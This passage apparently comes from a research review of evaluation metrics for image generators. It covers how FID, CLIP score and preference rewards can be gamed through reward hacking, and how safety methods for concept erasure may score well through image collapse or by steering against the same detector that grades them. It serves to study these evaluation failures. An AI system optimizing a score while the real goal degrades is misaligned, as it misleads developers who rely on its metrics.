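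The models in this comparison were trained on SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes are good evidence that the combination improves images, but they don't show that training on FID alone would. The researchers also inspected images themselves. They report that the Inception-trained pMF-B looked better than its base model, but that models trained on newer encoders generated better-looking objects despite a much higher FID.

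Other results suggest that training on FID alone can do harm. JiT-L normally needs up to 200 evaluations of its network to generate one image, and Yang and colleagues trained it to use one. When they trained it with Inception as the only encoder, FID improved from 2.59 to 0.73, but the six-encoder score worsened from 10.73 to 12.75. The smaller and larger versions of JiT showed the same pattern. The switch to a single evaluation may explain part of the worsening, but the version trained on three encoders also used a single evaluation, and its six-encoder score was 3.24.

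In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its FID improved from the base model's 3.31 to 2.09, but its six-encoder score worsened from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors. In early experiments, the researchers had repeatedly seen poor images with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1. A very good FID is therefore weak evidence of quality when a developer has trained the model on it.

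### Visible noise that lowers FID

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found a simpler example. They left pMF-B unchanged and trained a noise pattern to add to its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern was clearly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Unlike Chen's noise images, these still showed recognizable objects, so the result is closer to what a real generator might produce.

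They also tracked a JiT-B model during training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Someone who watched only FID would have seen progress and kept training.

The proposed remedy, AdvFD, adds an encoder that changes during training. One update adjusts this encoder to increase the distance between real and generated images, and the next adjusts the generator to reduce it. If the generator starts to exploit a weakness in the encoder, the encoder can shift to features that still distinguish real from generated images. The objective also includes the usual fixed encoders.

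The extra encoder can easily inflate the distance without revealing any new difference between the images, because multiplying all its features by 10 multiplies the distance by 100. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images have a standard mean and covariance. Without the rescaling, JiT-B ended with an FID of 10.69 and badly degraded images.

AdvFD was tested on the average ratio for three encoders that neither it nor FD-loss used in training: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. Compared with FD-loss on the same three fixed encoders, AdvFD lowered this average from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for the largest pMF model. Both averages are still well above the 1.0 of real photographs, and the evidence comes from encoders and example images rather than human ratings.

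### Higher CLIP scores without the requested change

This problem was documented earlier for CLIP score. In 2021, Nichol, Dhariwal and others at OpenAI introduced the text-to-image model GLIDE and compared two ways to steer it toward a prompt. One used feedback from CLIP, and the other used only the generator's own predictions with and without the prompt. CLIP feedback raised CLIP scores more, but people preferred the other method's images for both realism and how well they matched the prompt. Human ratings of LAFITE, which used CLIP feedback during training, fit the same pattern.

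Training a network to raise CLIP score can succeed without producing the requested change. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong et al., 2026) edits an existing picture by training a small network to raise a chosen score while keeping the picture close to the original. When the request was for sunglasses on a face and the objective was CLIP score, the cosine similarity rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

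On the hundred-point scale, that is a gain of 13.3 points, about the same as the gap between the base model and the collapsed EraseDiff model, though the versions of CLIP may differ. When Zhou and colleagues added guidance from the difference between the generator's predictions for the original description and for the requested one, the sunglasses did appear. That picture scored only 0.271, so the failed edit had a much higher CLIP score than the successful one.

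This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often such edits fail. Over 300 pairs of a face and a requested change, FASTER had the highest average CLIP score of seven methods, at 0.354. It also had the best average ImageReward, which it had not optimized, but came sixth on HPSv2, another model of human preferences. Optimizing CLIP score thus produced some gains on other metrics, but nobody had checked by hand how many of the requested changes were visible.

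### Rewards that conflict

Researchers usually call a score that a model trains on its reward. Reward hacking is a Goodhart effect in which the reward rises while the images get worse. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, followed a text-to-image model as it trained on CLIP score alone. They also computed ICT, which measures agreement between image and text, and two scores meant to predict human preferences, HPS and HP. These are the changes from the base model:

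| Training steps | CLIP score | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the gain in CLIP score came in the first 200 steps, with almost no loss on the preference scores. In the last 100 steps, CLIP score gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. The rise in ICT suggests that the higher CLIP score at least partly reflects a closer match between images and prompts. Training seems to have traded general appeal for that closer match.

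Ba and colleagues also measured how often each reward gave the higher score to the image that people preferred in a pair. CLIP score did so 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that rewards that predict human preference less well are easier to hack. That is plausible, but their ranking is not fully independent, because ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by Ba and others.

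In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rewards. They trained a model called Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The first was HPS, a version of CLIP further trained on human preferences. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects. The third was ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. They did not test plain CLIP score, so the study is evidence only about related rewards.

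Each reward mostly improved scores of its own type. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for objects and prompt adherence, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The images were oversaturated. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had the opposite effect on the scores and led to simpler scenes with a centered object. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colors were still too strong.

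All four models also produced malformed images, with distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the rewards could not detect such faults. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had marked as free of artifacts and one with artifacts, and counted which image got the higher score:

| Reward | Higher for the clean image | Tie | Higher for the image with artifacts |
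|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS was hardly better than guessing. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images in a pair the same score, so training on them did little to discourage artifacts. ImageReward, which Lee and Kim used as a proxy for image quality, scored the malformed image higher in almost a third of the pairs.

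The researchers added their own score, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labeled images, which probably helped ArtifactReward on these pairs because they are similar to those images.

The effect of the original rewards on realism depended on the model. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, training on HPS raised the realism of the small version of Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45, despite the artifacts, but lowered that of the larger version from 0.55 to 0.47. The small model may have improved because it had more room for real improvement. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.58 for the small version and 0.66 for the larger one, but somewhat lowered aesthetic scores. Human ratings would make these gains more convincing,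 because ArtifactReward and the judge are both vision-language models and may overlook the same faults.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward hacking is unavoidable when a model is trained on the reward alone. The argument concerns a model that can assign any probability to any image and is trained only to maximize the average reward for a prompt.

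Suppose only three images are possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A model that generates each a third of the time has an average reward of 0.8. Shifting probability to the 0.9 image raises the average until the model generates only that image and the average is 0.9. The same reasoning applies to any number of images, so the model with the highest average reward generates a single image for each prompt.

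The mathematics is sound if a single image has the highest reward, but it shows only that a loss of variety is "inevitable". The image that remains need not be bad, and with a perfect reward it would be the one people like best. Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking isn't due to deficiencies in existing rewards. That is true of the loss of variety, but not of missing sunglasses or duplicated limbs, which a better reward could penalize.

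The result also describes where unlimited training would end. Real models have limited flexibility and train for a limited time, and developers can stop early. Even so, Jena and colleagues found severe loss of variety in practice. After training on PickScore, another preference score, a model drew an astronaut on a unicorn in almost the same pose and setting for every seed.

This argument covers rewards that judge one image at a time, such as CLIP score. It doesn't carry over to FID, which compares sets. If a model produced only one image, its features would have no covariance, and the formula would give

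$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

If a model generates the same image every time, the covariance term in FID equals the total variance of the real images' features, so the model gets a poor score. Training on FID therefore rewards varied features, although the varied images may still look bad. An average CLIP score can't detect a loss of variety.

### Penalties for drifting away

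The most common remedy is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The developer subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's distribution of images differs from the old one. For a model that can represent any distribution, the best solution is known:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\lambda}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward of image $x$, and $p_{\text{base}}(x)$ is its probability under the base model. Suppose two images are equally likely under the base model and have rewards of 0.30 and 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the first becomes $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second. With $\lambda = 0.005$, it becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely, so the model almost never generates the second.

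The penalty therefore keeps more variety and stops the model from moving far toward images the base model would almost never produce, but it doesn't correct the reward. If the image with a reward of 0.30 has no sunglasses and the other does, training still favors the wrong image, though less strongly than it would without the penalty.

The penalty is also awkward to use. The exact divergence is hard to compute for diffusion models, so Jena and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at each step. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ before training, and each attempt took 32 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor. The best value also differed between models. With a PickScore reward, Stable Diffusion XL worked well at $\lambda = 10$, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

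An option that takes less compute is to train without a penalty and then apply only part of the change, such as half the difference between the new and old weights. Jena and colleagues propose a more selective mixture, Annealed Importance Guidance. It uses the base model for the early denoising steps, which largely determine the composition, and gradually shifts to the trained model for the later steps, which add detail. A user can adjust the mixture without retraining.

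In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred this mixture to the trained model alone for both variety and quality, and saw no loss in how well images matched their prompts. This is good evidence that mixing helps, but the study did not compare the mixture with the KL penalty or with partial weight changes. The evidence that it beats those methods comes only from automatic scores, including FID against the base model.

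### Several rewards and early stopping

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on using one target for every prompt. Some prompts allow much higher rewards than others, and once a model has drawn the best possible image for a difficult prompt, it can raise its reward further only by exploiting errors in the score. Their formula for the usual objective subtracts the reward from a fixed constant, but the constant doesn't affect the direction of training. The harm must therefore come from training the model to keep raising its reward after it has reached a prompt's limit.

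One training method sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates many images from the prompt and counts an image as weaker if another beats it on at least one reward and matches or beats it on the rest. Training then moves the weaker images' rewards toward those of the remaining images. A vision-language model checks for early signs of damage, removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results to those of other methods in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17.1% of images improved on all four rewards, so the rewards still conflicted.

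Stopping early is simpler. In Ba and colleagues' run on CLIP score, stopping after 200 steps would have kept a 3.4% gain with almost no loss elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they edited three images with ImageReward as the objective. At the strongest setting, the ImageReward score was little higher than at moderate settings, while HPSv2, CLIP score and an aesthetic score all declined as editing went on.

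The reward can't show when to stop training, because it keeps rising or levels off while the damage grows. A developer needs a held-out metric that can detect the damage, and another automatic score may not be enough. In Hong and colleagues' study, a developer who trained on HPS and checked with Grounding DINO would have noticed missing objects but probably missed most of the duplicated limbs, because Grounding DINO gave the clean and malformed images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

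## Do safety interventions gain from the way they are scored?

Some safety interventions do gain from the way they are scored. In a few experiments, a safety score improved because the images no longer showed anything recognizable, or a utility score improved because the training prompts resembled the test prompts. More often, the evaluation makes such a gain possible, but there is no proof that the method benefited. None of the evidence shows that researchers deliberately exploited a score.

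### Collapse counted as safety

A detector that looks for exposed body parts finds none in an image of noise. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that NudeNet and Q16 therefore often label collapsed images as safe. They support this with reasoning and example images, including one that very strong guidance had reduced to noise and NudeNet labeled safe. These examples show that the error happens but don't establish how often.

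An experiment by Kumar and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards and measured the average unsafe score that NudeNet gave the images from nudity prompts:

| Training reward | Unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Match harmless prompts, avoid matching nudity prompts | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
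| The same, plus a penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Only avoid matching nudity prompts | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Kumar and colleagues' own reward | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The model that only had to avoid matching nudity prompts learned to produce blurred images without structure. This collapse improved its unsafe score, and by that score alone it would look much safer than two models that still worked. Kumar and colleagues present it as a failure, and the damage shows in both CLIP score and FID.

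Researchers usually compute those two scores on benign prompts, so the scores would not detect a collapse that occurred only on risky ones. Kil and colleagues point this out and propose a check on the risky prompts.

### Four labels instead of two

The protocol uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to give each image one of four labels. For nudity, "not relevant" means the image shows no person, and "safe" means the person is fully covered. "Partial" includes swimsuits, underwear and similar exposure, and "full" means explicit nudity. The safety rate is the share of images labeled safe or partial, so an image without a person counts against the method.

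The protocol changes the ranking of methods considerably. These are percentages for the same images from 79 adversarial prompts in the Ring-A-Bell benchmark. SAFREE removes the unsafe part of a prompt's vectors, SGF adds further guidance during sampling, and EBSG is Kil and colleagues' own method:

| Model | Flagged by NudeNet | Safety rate | Full | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.3 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
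| SDD | 25.3 | 88.6 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| RECE | 8.9 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| SAFREE | 8.9 | 83.5 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 1.3 | 84.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| EBSG | 11.4 | 96.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

RECE and SAFREE have the same flag rate, but almost half of RECE's images show no person. SDD scores much worse than RECE under NudeNet but much better under the four labels.

The "not relevant" label covers a sharp picture of an empty beach as well as noise. When Kil and colleagues inspected the images with this label in a separate test of EBSG, all of them were coherent. The 45.6% for RECE therefore shows that RECE often left out the person, not that its images collapsed. Whether that is a failure depends on who wrote the prompt. A company may not mind giving an attacker an empty beach, but an ordinary user whose prompt accidentally triggers the safeguard would probably want a clothed person.

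A stress test shows how strong guidance can produce such results. Kil and colleagues removed a cap on the guidance in Safe Latent Diffusion and greatly increased its strength on 60 sexual prompts. None of the method's four versions produced images labeled as full nudity, but between 33% and 85% of their images were not relevant. A detector that caught only full nudity would have given all four a perfect score. Because the test used a modified method at an extreme setting, it doesn't show how the standard version behaves.

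The results for self-harm are harder to interpret. On 60 prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest standard setting had both the lowest Q16 flag rate (13.3%) and the lowest safety rate (5.0%) of all the methods. At least 81.7% of its images therefore passed Q16 without being labeled safe or partial. These images could be irrelevant, which would support the collapse explanation, or harmful but missed by Q16.

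To test the labels, 20 volunteers cast 1,662 votes on images from eight categories of harm. For the 328 images with at least three votes, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same label as the majority 62.2% of the time. If "safe" and "partial" count as one label, agreement rises to 82.6%, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content. The model was most accurate on "not relevant", the label that matters most for collapse. People agreed with all 79 of its "not relevant" labels, and it missed only four such images. It labeled images "full" far too often, and people agreed with only 32 of those 85 labels.

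A method can also gain from the protocol itself. A model that answered every nudity prompt with the same picture of a clothed woman would have a safety rate of 100%. EBSG steers parts of the image toward safe alternatives such as "clothed person", which is close to what the safe label requires. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a strong setting can turn a detailed prompt into a generic scene with a clothed person. EBSG comes first on all four of their nudity benchmarks by safety rate, but on none of them by NudeNet. This is a reason to want the same comparison from researchers who have no method of their own in it, though it doesn't show that the four labels are wrong.

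### Steering with the detector that gives the grade

Some methods use a detector while generating an image, and researchers then grade the result with the same detector. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduce one called STG. During denoising, it predicts the finished image $\hat x_0$ and runs NudeNet on the prediction. It then changes the prompt's vectors $c$ to make the detector less confident:

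$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\, \nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$$

Here $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidences for exposed parts, and $\rho$ sets the size of the update. If NudeNet finds two exposed parts with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, $g$ is −1.2, and the update moves the vectors in the direction that raises $g$ toward zero. This can remove the nudity or change how it is drawn so that NudeNet misses it.

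Na and colleagues recognized that grading STG with NudeNet, the same detector that steers it, could bias the result, so they graded the images again with a classifier from the company Falconsai. Some individual results changed, but STG still blocked more nudity than the other methods at a similar LPIPS distance from the original images. This is good evidence that most of STG's lead is real, though using NudeNet for both steering and grading could still account for a smaller part of it. Human labels would be a stronger check.

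For violence, STG instead uses CLIP to steer generation away from the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". GPT-4o was the main grader and Q16 was the second detector, and their scores had a correlation of 0.943 across methods and settings. But Q16 uses CLIP features, so it is less independent of STG than GPT-4o is. Agreement with Q16 therefore adds less evidence than the Falconsai test does in the nudity evaluation.

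Kil and colleagues' results show a more suspicious pattern. In their setup, SAFREE + SGF uses NudeNet during generation. On P4DN, a set of 151 adversarial nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of this method's images, but Qwen3-VL-8B labeled 25.8% of them "full". For the other twelve models, including the base model, NudeNet flagged more images than Qwen3-VL-8B labeled "full". On MMA-Diffusion, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, SAFREE + SGF was again the only model for which NudeNet flagged fewer images (12.5%) than Qwen3-VL-8B labeled "full" (18.6%).

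We would expect this if the method had partly learned to avoid detection by NudeNet rather than to avoid nudity. The evidence is inconclusive, because Qwen3-VL-8B labels too many images "full", and SAFREE with Safe Denoiser, which also uses NudeNet during generation, doesn't show the pattern. To check this, people would have to look at the images that NudeNet passed and Qwen3-VL-8B labeled "full".

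### One encoder in several roles

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, and researchers often compute CLIP score with the same version of CLIP. STG uses this version to steer images away from violence, and Kil and colleagues ran Q16 on this version too. The same network can therefore help to encode the prompt, make the image safer, detect any harm that remains and measure the remaining utility.

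CLIP score may miss errors on prompts that its encoder barely distinguishes. An intervention that mostly causes such errors will look better than one that does as much damage by leaving out objects.

An intervention could gain from the image generator and the CLIP scorer sharing a text encoder, but no experiment here measures such a gain. When an intervention retrains the text encoder, the scorer normally still uses the original, not the retrained version. Researchers could estimate the effect by scoring the same images with a CLIP model trained separately on other data. If the ranking of the methods changed, the shared encoder could be the reason, but so could a difference in general accuracy between the two CLIP models.

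### Training and tuning close to the test

SafeDiffusion-R1, Kumar and colleagues' model, trains on a reward from the CLIP-based preference model HPSv2. For a harmless prompt, the reward is the cosine between the vectors of the image and the prompt. For an unsafe prompt, the method first moves the prompt's vector $z$ toward safety:

$$z' = \frac{z + \alpha v}{\lVert z + \alpha v \rVert}$$

The vector $v$ has length 1 and points from the average of a few unsafe phrases, such as "pornographic material", to the average of a few safe ones, such as "appropriate image". The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5.

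Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and $v$ is (1, 0). An unsafe prompt and the explicit image it asks for both have the vector (−0.6, 0.8), while a clothed version of the image has (0, 1). Without steering, the explicit image gets a reward of 1.0 and the clothed one 0.8. Steering changes the prompt's vector to about (−0.12, 0.99), so the reward becomes 0.87 for the explicit image and 0.99 for the clothed one. The model now gets a higher reward for the clothed image, even though it still receives the original prompt.

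The tests overlap with this reward to different degrees. HPSv2 supplies the reward, so a chart of HPSv2 scores during training mainly shows that the optimization worked. NudeNet and Q16 are better tests because they are not part of the reward, although the researchers chose $\alpha$ by the nudity rate on validation prompts. The chatbot Grok wrote both the roughly 1,900 nudity prompts used in training and more than 2,200 others used in testing. A low unsafe score on those test prompts is weaker evidence than a low flag rate on I2P, whose prompts come from real users.

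Two-object success on GenEval rose from 40% to 61%, but training on nudity prompts alone accounts for only about 4 points of that rise. The rest came from adding training prompts that resemble GenEval's. The higher score probably reflects a real improvement in drawing two objects, though it came from training close to the test and didn't extend to every skill. Counting accuracy was 35.0% after training on nudity prompts alone and 30.0% with the added prompts, slightly below the base model's 31.6%.

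The same could happen with COCO if a method used COCO captions as examples of what to preserve and then reported FID and CLIP score on other COCO captions. The scores would measure how well it preserved that kind of image, and might overstate how well it still handled drawings, long prompts or unusual subjects. SafeDiffusion-R1 did not train on COCO captions, and EBSG and STG involve no training, so the results here can't show how large this effect is.

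Most of EBSG's lead over TRCE, the best competing method, depends on using separate settings for each category of prompt. EBSG's average safety rate over seven categories of I2P prompts was 73.6% with separate settings and 66.0% with one shared setting, while TRCE's was 64.8%. Part of the lead could come from fitting the settings to noise if the researchers chose them using the same 60 prompts per category that they used for scoring.

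Kumar and colleagues' summary of their results also makes the method look better than any single model they tested. It reports 15 nudity detections on I2P and an overall Q16 flag rate of 18.07%, and a reader would expect one model to achieve both. In the detailed results, the version with 15 detections has a Q16 rate of 33.43%, and the version with a rate of 18.07% has 31 detections. The difference in nudity is trivial, since nearly all the extra detections are feet, bellies and armpits, but the difference in Q16 rate is not.

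### Any decrease counts as success

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, use a very lenient success rule for artistic styles. They generate an image with the base model and another with the altered model from the same prompt and seed. The erasure counts as successful if the second image has a lower CLIP score, by any amount. With $s_i$ as the score for prompt $i$, the success rate over $N$ prompts is

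$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{altered}} < s_i^{\text{base}}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A fall from 30.00 to 29.99 is a success, and so is a fall caused by noise. If an intervention changed images slightly at random and left the style intact, about half the scores would fall, so a success rate of 50% can mean no effect at all.

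FIA, the method introduced in *Forget-It-All*, has the highest success rate, 83.4%. It also has the lowest average CLIP score for the erased styles, so the lenient rule alone doesn't explain its lead. But four of the seven other methods have success rates below 50%, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. ESD lowered the average CLIP score from 42.10 to 33.62 but succeeded on only 39.2% of prompts. If both figures cover the same images, the scores that fell must have dropped by an average of at least 8.48 / 0.392 ≈ 21.6 points, about half the base model's score. *Forget-It-All* more likely computed the two figures in different ways.

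### Combined scores

Deng and colleagues also merge erasure and preservation into one number. They erased five kinds of object, kept five others, and used a classifier to check which ones still appeared. If $F$ is the share of images in which the classifier still recognizes an erased object and $P$ is the same share for the objects to keep, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{2P(1-F)}{P + (1-F)}$$

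ConceptPrune, which removes individual connections from the network, has $F$ = 2.7% and $P$ = 52.4%, for an overall score of 68.1%. Concept Ablation has $F$ = 41.1% and $P$ = 78.1%, for 67.2%. ConceptPrune ranks higher even though the classifier failed to recognize almost half the objects that ConceptPrune should have kept. Its worst result was for gas pumps, which were recognized in only 22.5% of images. Neither $P$, which is an average, nor the overall score calculated from it shows this result.

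A harmonic mean at least punishes imbalance more than an ordinary average, which would put ConceptPrune ahead by 74.9% to 68.5%. It can't correct for a component that stays high after a collapse, as CLIP score does. Suppose a study combined the reduction in flag rate with the share of the CLIP score retained. With a 98% reduction in flagged images, a collapsed model that kept 57% of its CLIP score, as EraseDiff did, would get

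$$\frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.57}{0.98 + 0.57} \approx 0.72$$

A mild intervention that cut flagged images by 55% and kept 99% of the CLIP score would get a combined score of 0.71, lower than an unusable model would get.

For artistic styles, Deng and colleagues instead average each method's rank on four measures. Two of these, the success rate and the average CLIP score for the erased styles, measure nearly the same thing, so the average counts CLIP-based erasure twice. FIA has the best average rank, 2.5, followed by MACE with 3.75. Without the success rate, FIA would still lead with 3.0, but MACE would fall behind both SPM and Concept Ablation. Ranks also ignore how much the methods differ. In FID, second and third place are 0.1 points apart and seventh and eighth are 1.7 points apart, but both gaps count as one rank.

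A cutoff can have a similar effect. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) reports that its method can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best alternative while image quality remains acceptable. A stricter or looser standard for acceptable quality could change that multiple.

### The case for common scores

Researchers have good reasons to keep using familiar scores. If they invented a new score for every paper, they could choose one that favored their own method, and readers couldn't compare methods across papers. Using the same detector and threshold limits that freedom. The detector's errors also matter little to a ranking when they affect all methods equally, though RECE and SAFREE show that they don't always do so.

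Several of these researchers also published evidence against their own interests. Kil and colleagues report NudeNet results that make EBSG look worse, and warn that a difference in rankings doesn't show which judge is right. Na and colleagues added second detectors for both nudity and violence. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading FID as a direct measure of image quality, which is sound but also excuses their own model's high FID. They suggest that competing methods often get a lower FID by reducing variety or smoothing textures, but support this only with example images.

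Detection counts can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. Kumar et al. and *Forget-It-All* both count NudeNet detections on I2P at a threshold of 0.6. Their counts for UCE, Concept Ablation and the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion are identical for every body part, almost certainly because the papers reused published numbers. But the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, has 646 detections in one paper and 743 in the other. The difference of 97 is larger than the total for either paper's own method, so detection counts from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods unless someone reruns all the methods under the same conditions.

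## Do newer metrics of fidelity and adherence track people better?

Newer metrics usually match human judgment better than FID, CLIP score and LPIPS do, but the improvement varies a lot between tests, and some tests show none. Nearly all of these tests used ordinary image generators, so they provide little evidence of how well the newer metrics detect damage from a safety intervention.

### CMMD

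FID combines an encoder with a distance formula, and CMMD replaces both. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed computing the maximum mean discrepancy between the CLIP vectors of two sets of images:

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = 1000\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\big), \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors of two random reference images, and $y$ and $y'$ are the vectors of two random generated images. The kernel $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. CMMD is therefore near zero when images from different sets are as similar, on average, as images from the same set, and a lower score is nominally better.

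In principle, the CMMD formula can detect differences that FID can't. In the coin-flip example, FID is zero even though every generated value is −1 or +1. With $\sigma = 1$, the bracket in the CMMD formula is 0.5774 + 0.5677 − 2 × 0.5507 ≈ 0.044.

But CMMD uses $\sigma = 10$, and with that setting the same bracket is below 0.00000001. Researchers normally scale CLIP vectors to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4 and the exponent is at most 0.02 in size. Over such a short range the kernel is almost a straight line, and the formula reduces to

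$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx 10\,\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2$$

In practice, CMMD mostly compares the average CLIP vectors of the two sets. This helps explain why it needs far fewer images than FID, since an average is easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to stabilize, while CMMD gave consistent values with small sets. But CMMD largely ignores which features vary together, and it dilutes local damage as FID does.

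The human evidence for CMMD in *Rethinking FID* comes from one pair of models. Jayasumana and colleagues compared Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture over many steps, with a worse version made by stopping it early. Three raters compared the two versions' images for each of 1,633 prompts. They preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%. Lower scores are better on both CMMD and FID. CMMD was better for the full model (0.721 against 0.951), but FID was better for the early-stopped one (18.42 against 21.40). The test is small but relevant, because safety studies also compare a model with an altered copy of itself.

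### Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features

The other main replacement for FID keeps the formula but computes the means and covariances from the features of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The values are often in the hundreds, so they can't be compared with FIDs.

Stein and colleagues compared this distance with the human error rate, the share of images that participants wrongly judged to be real or fake. Across their 28 models of ImageNet, bedrooms and portraits, the correlation was −0.75 with DINOv2 features, −0.49 with CLIP features and −0.24 with Inception features. A perfect metric would reach −1, because the error rate should rise as the distance falls. If the relationships are linear, DINOv2 accounts for 56% of the variation in error rates and Inception for 6%.

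The choice of formula mattered less. With CLIP features, a kernel distance had a correlation of −0.48, almost the same as that of the Fréchet distance. The kernel differed from CMMD's, but the result suggests that much of CMMD's advantage over FID comes from its CLIP features.

Some of the remaining disagreement between DINOv2 and people is reasonable. For example, the strongly guided DiT had a worse DINOv2 distance than the ordinary version, which is consistent with its loss of variety. The 28 models date from 2023 or earlier, and none takes a written prompt. Lee and Pak also found that DINOv2 doesn't remove the influence of the reference set.

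### DreamSim

DreamSim, which Fu and others introduced in 2023, measures the similarity between two images, as LPIPS does. It combines the features of three encoders (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP), which its developers fine-tuned on human judgments of whole images. If $f(x)$ is the combined vector for image $x$, the distance is

$$d(x, x_0) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x_0)\big)$$

DreamSim gives each image one vector, whereas LPIPS compares features position by position. If DreamSim's encoder recorded only whether the dog, ball and grass in the earlier example were present, the original and a version with the dog and ball swapped would both have the vector (1, 1, 1), so their distance would be 0. A version without the ball would have the vector (1, 0, 1), at a cosine distance of 1 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.18 from the original. In the simplified LPIPS calculation, the swap counted as twice as large a change as the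 missing ball. DreamSim's real features depend somewhat on layout, but much less directly than those of LPIPS.

DreamSim agreed with people 96% of the time in the LipSim experiments, and LPIPS agreed with them 69.8% of the time on small patches, but the gap between these figures overstates how much better DreamSim is. Two people agreed with each other on only 73.9% of the patches, so no metric could have come close to 96% there.

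LPIPS and DreamSim can give quite different impressions of the same images. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (Seri, Malnick and Avidan, 2026) tests a method that starts sampling from noise shifted slightly toward real images that match the prompt. It generates four images per prompt and measures how much they differ. With the SeFi-Image generator, the method raised the average LPIPS distance by 2%, from 0.650 to 0.662, and the average DreamSim distance by 18%, from 0.323 to 0.382. This is consistent with the idea that LPIPS is already high for any two pictures with different layouts, but nobody asked people how varied the images looked.

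For a safety study, DreamSim is the more plausible measure of whether a benign image still shows much the same thing. It is a poor optimization target for developers, because small adversarial changes to an image can badly distort its scores.

### VQAScore

VQAScore, introduced by Lin and others in 2024, measures how well an image follows its prompt. A vision-language model receives the image $v$ and a question containing the whole prompt $t$, and the score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes":

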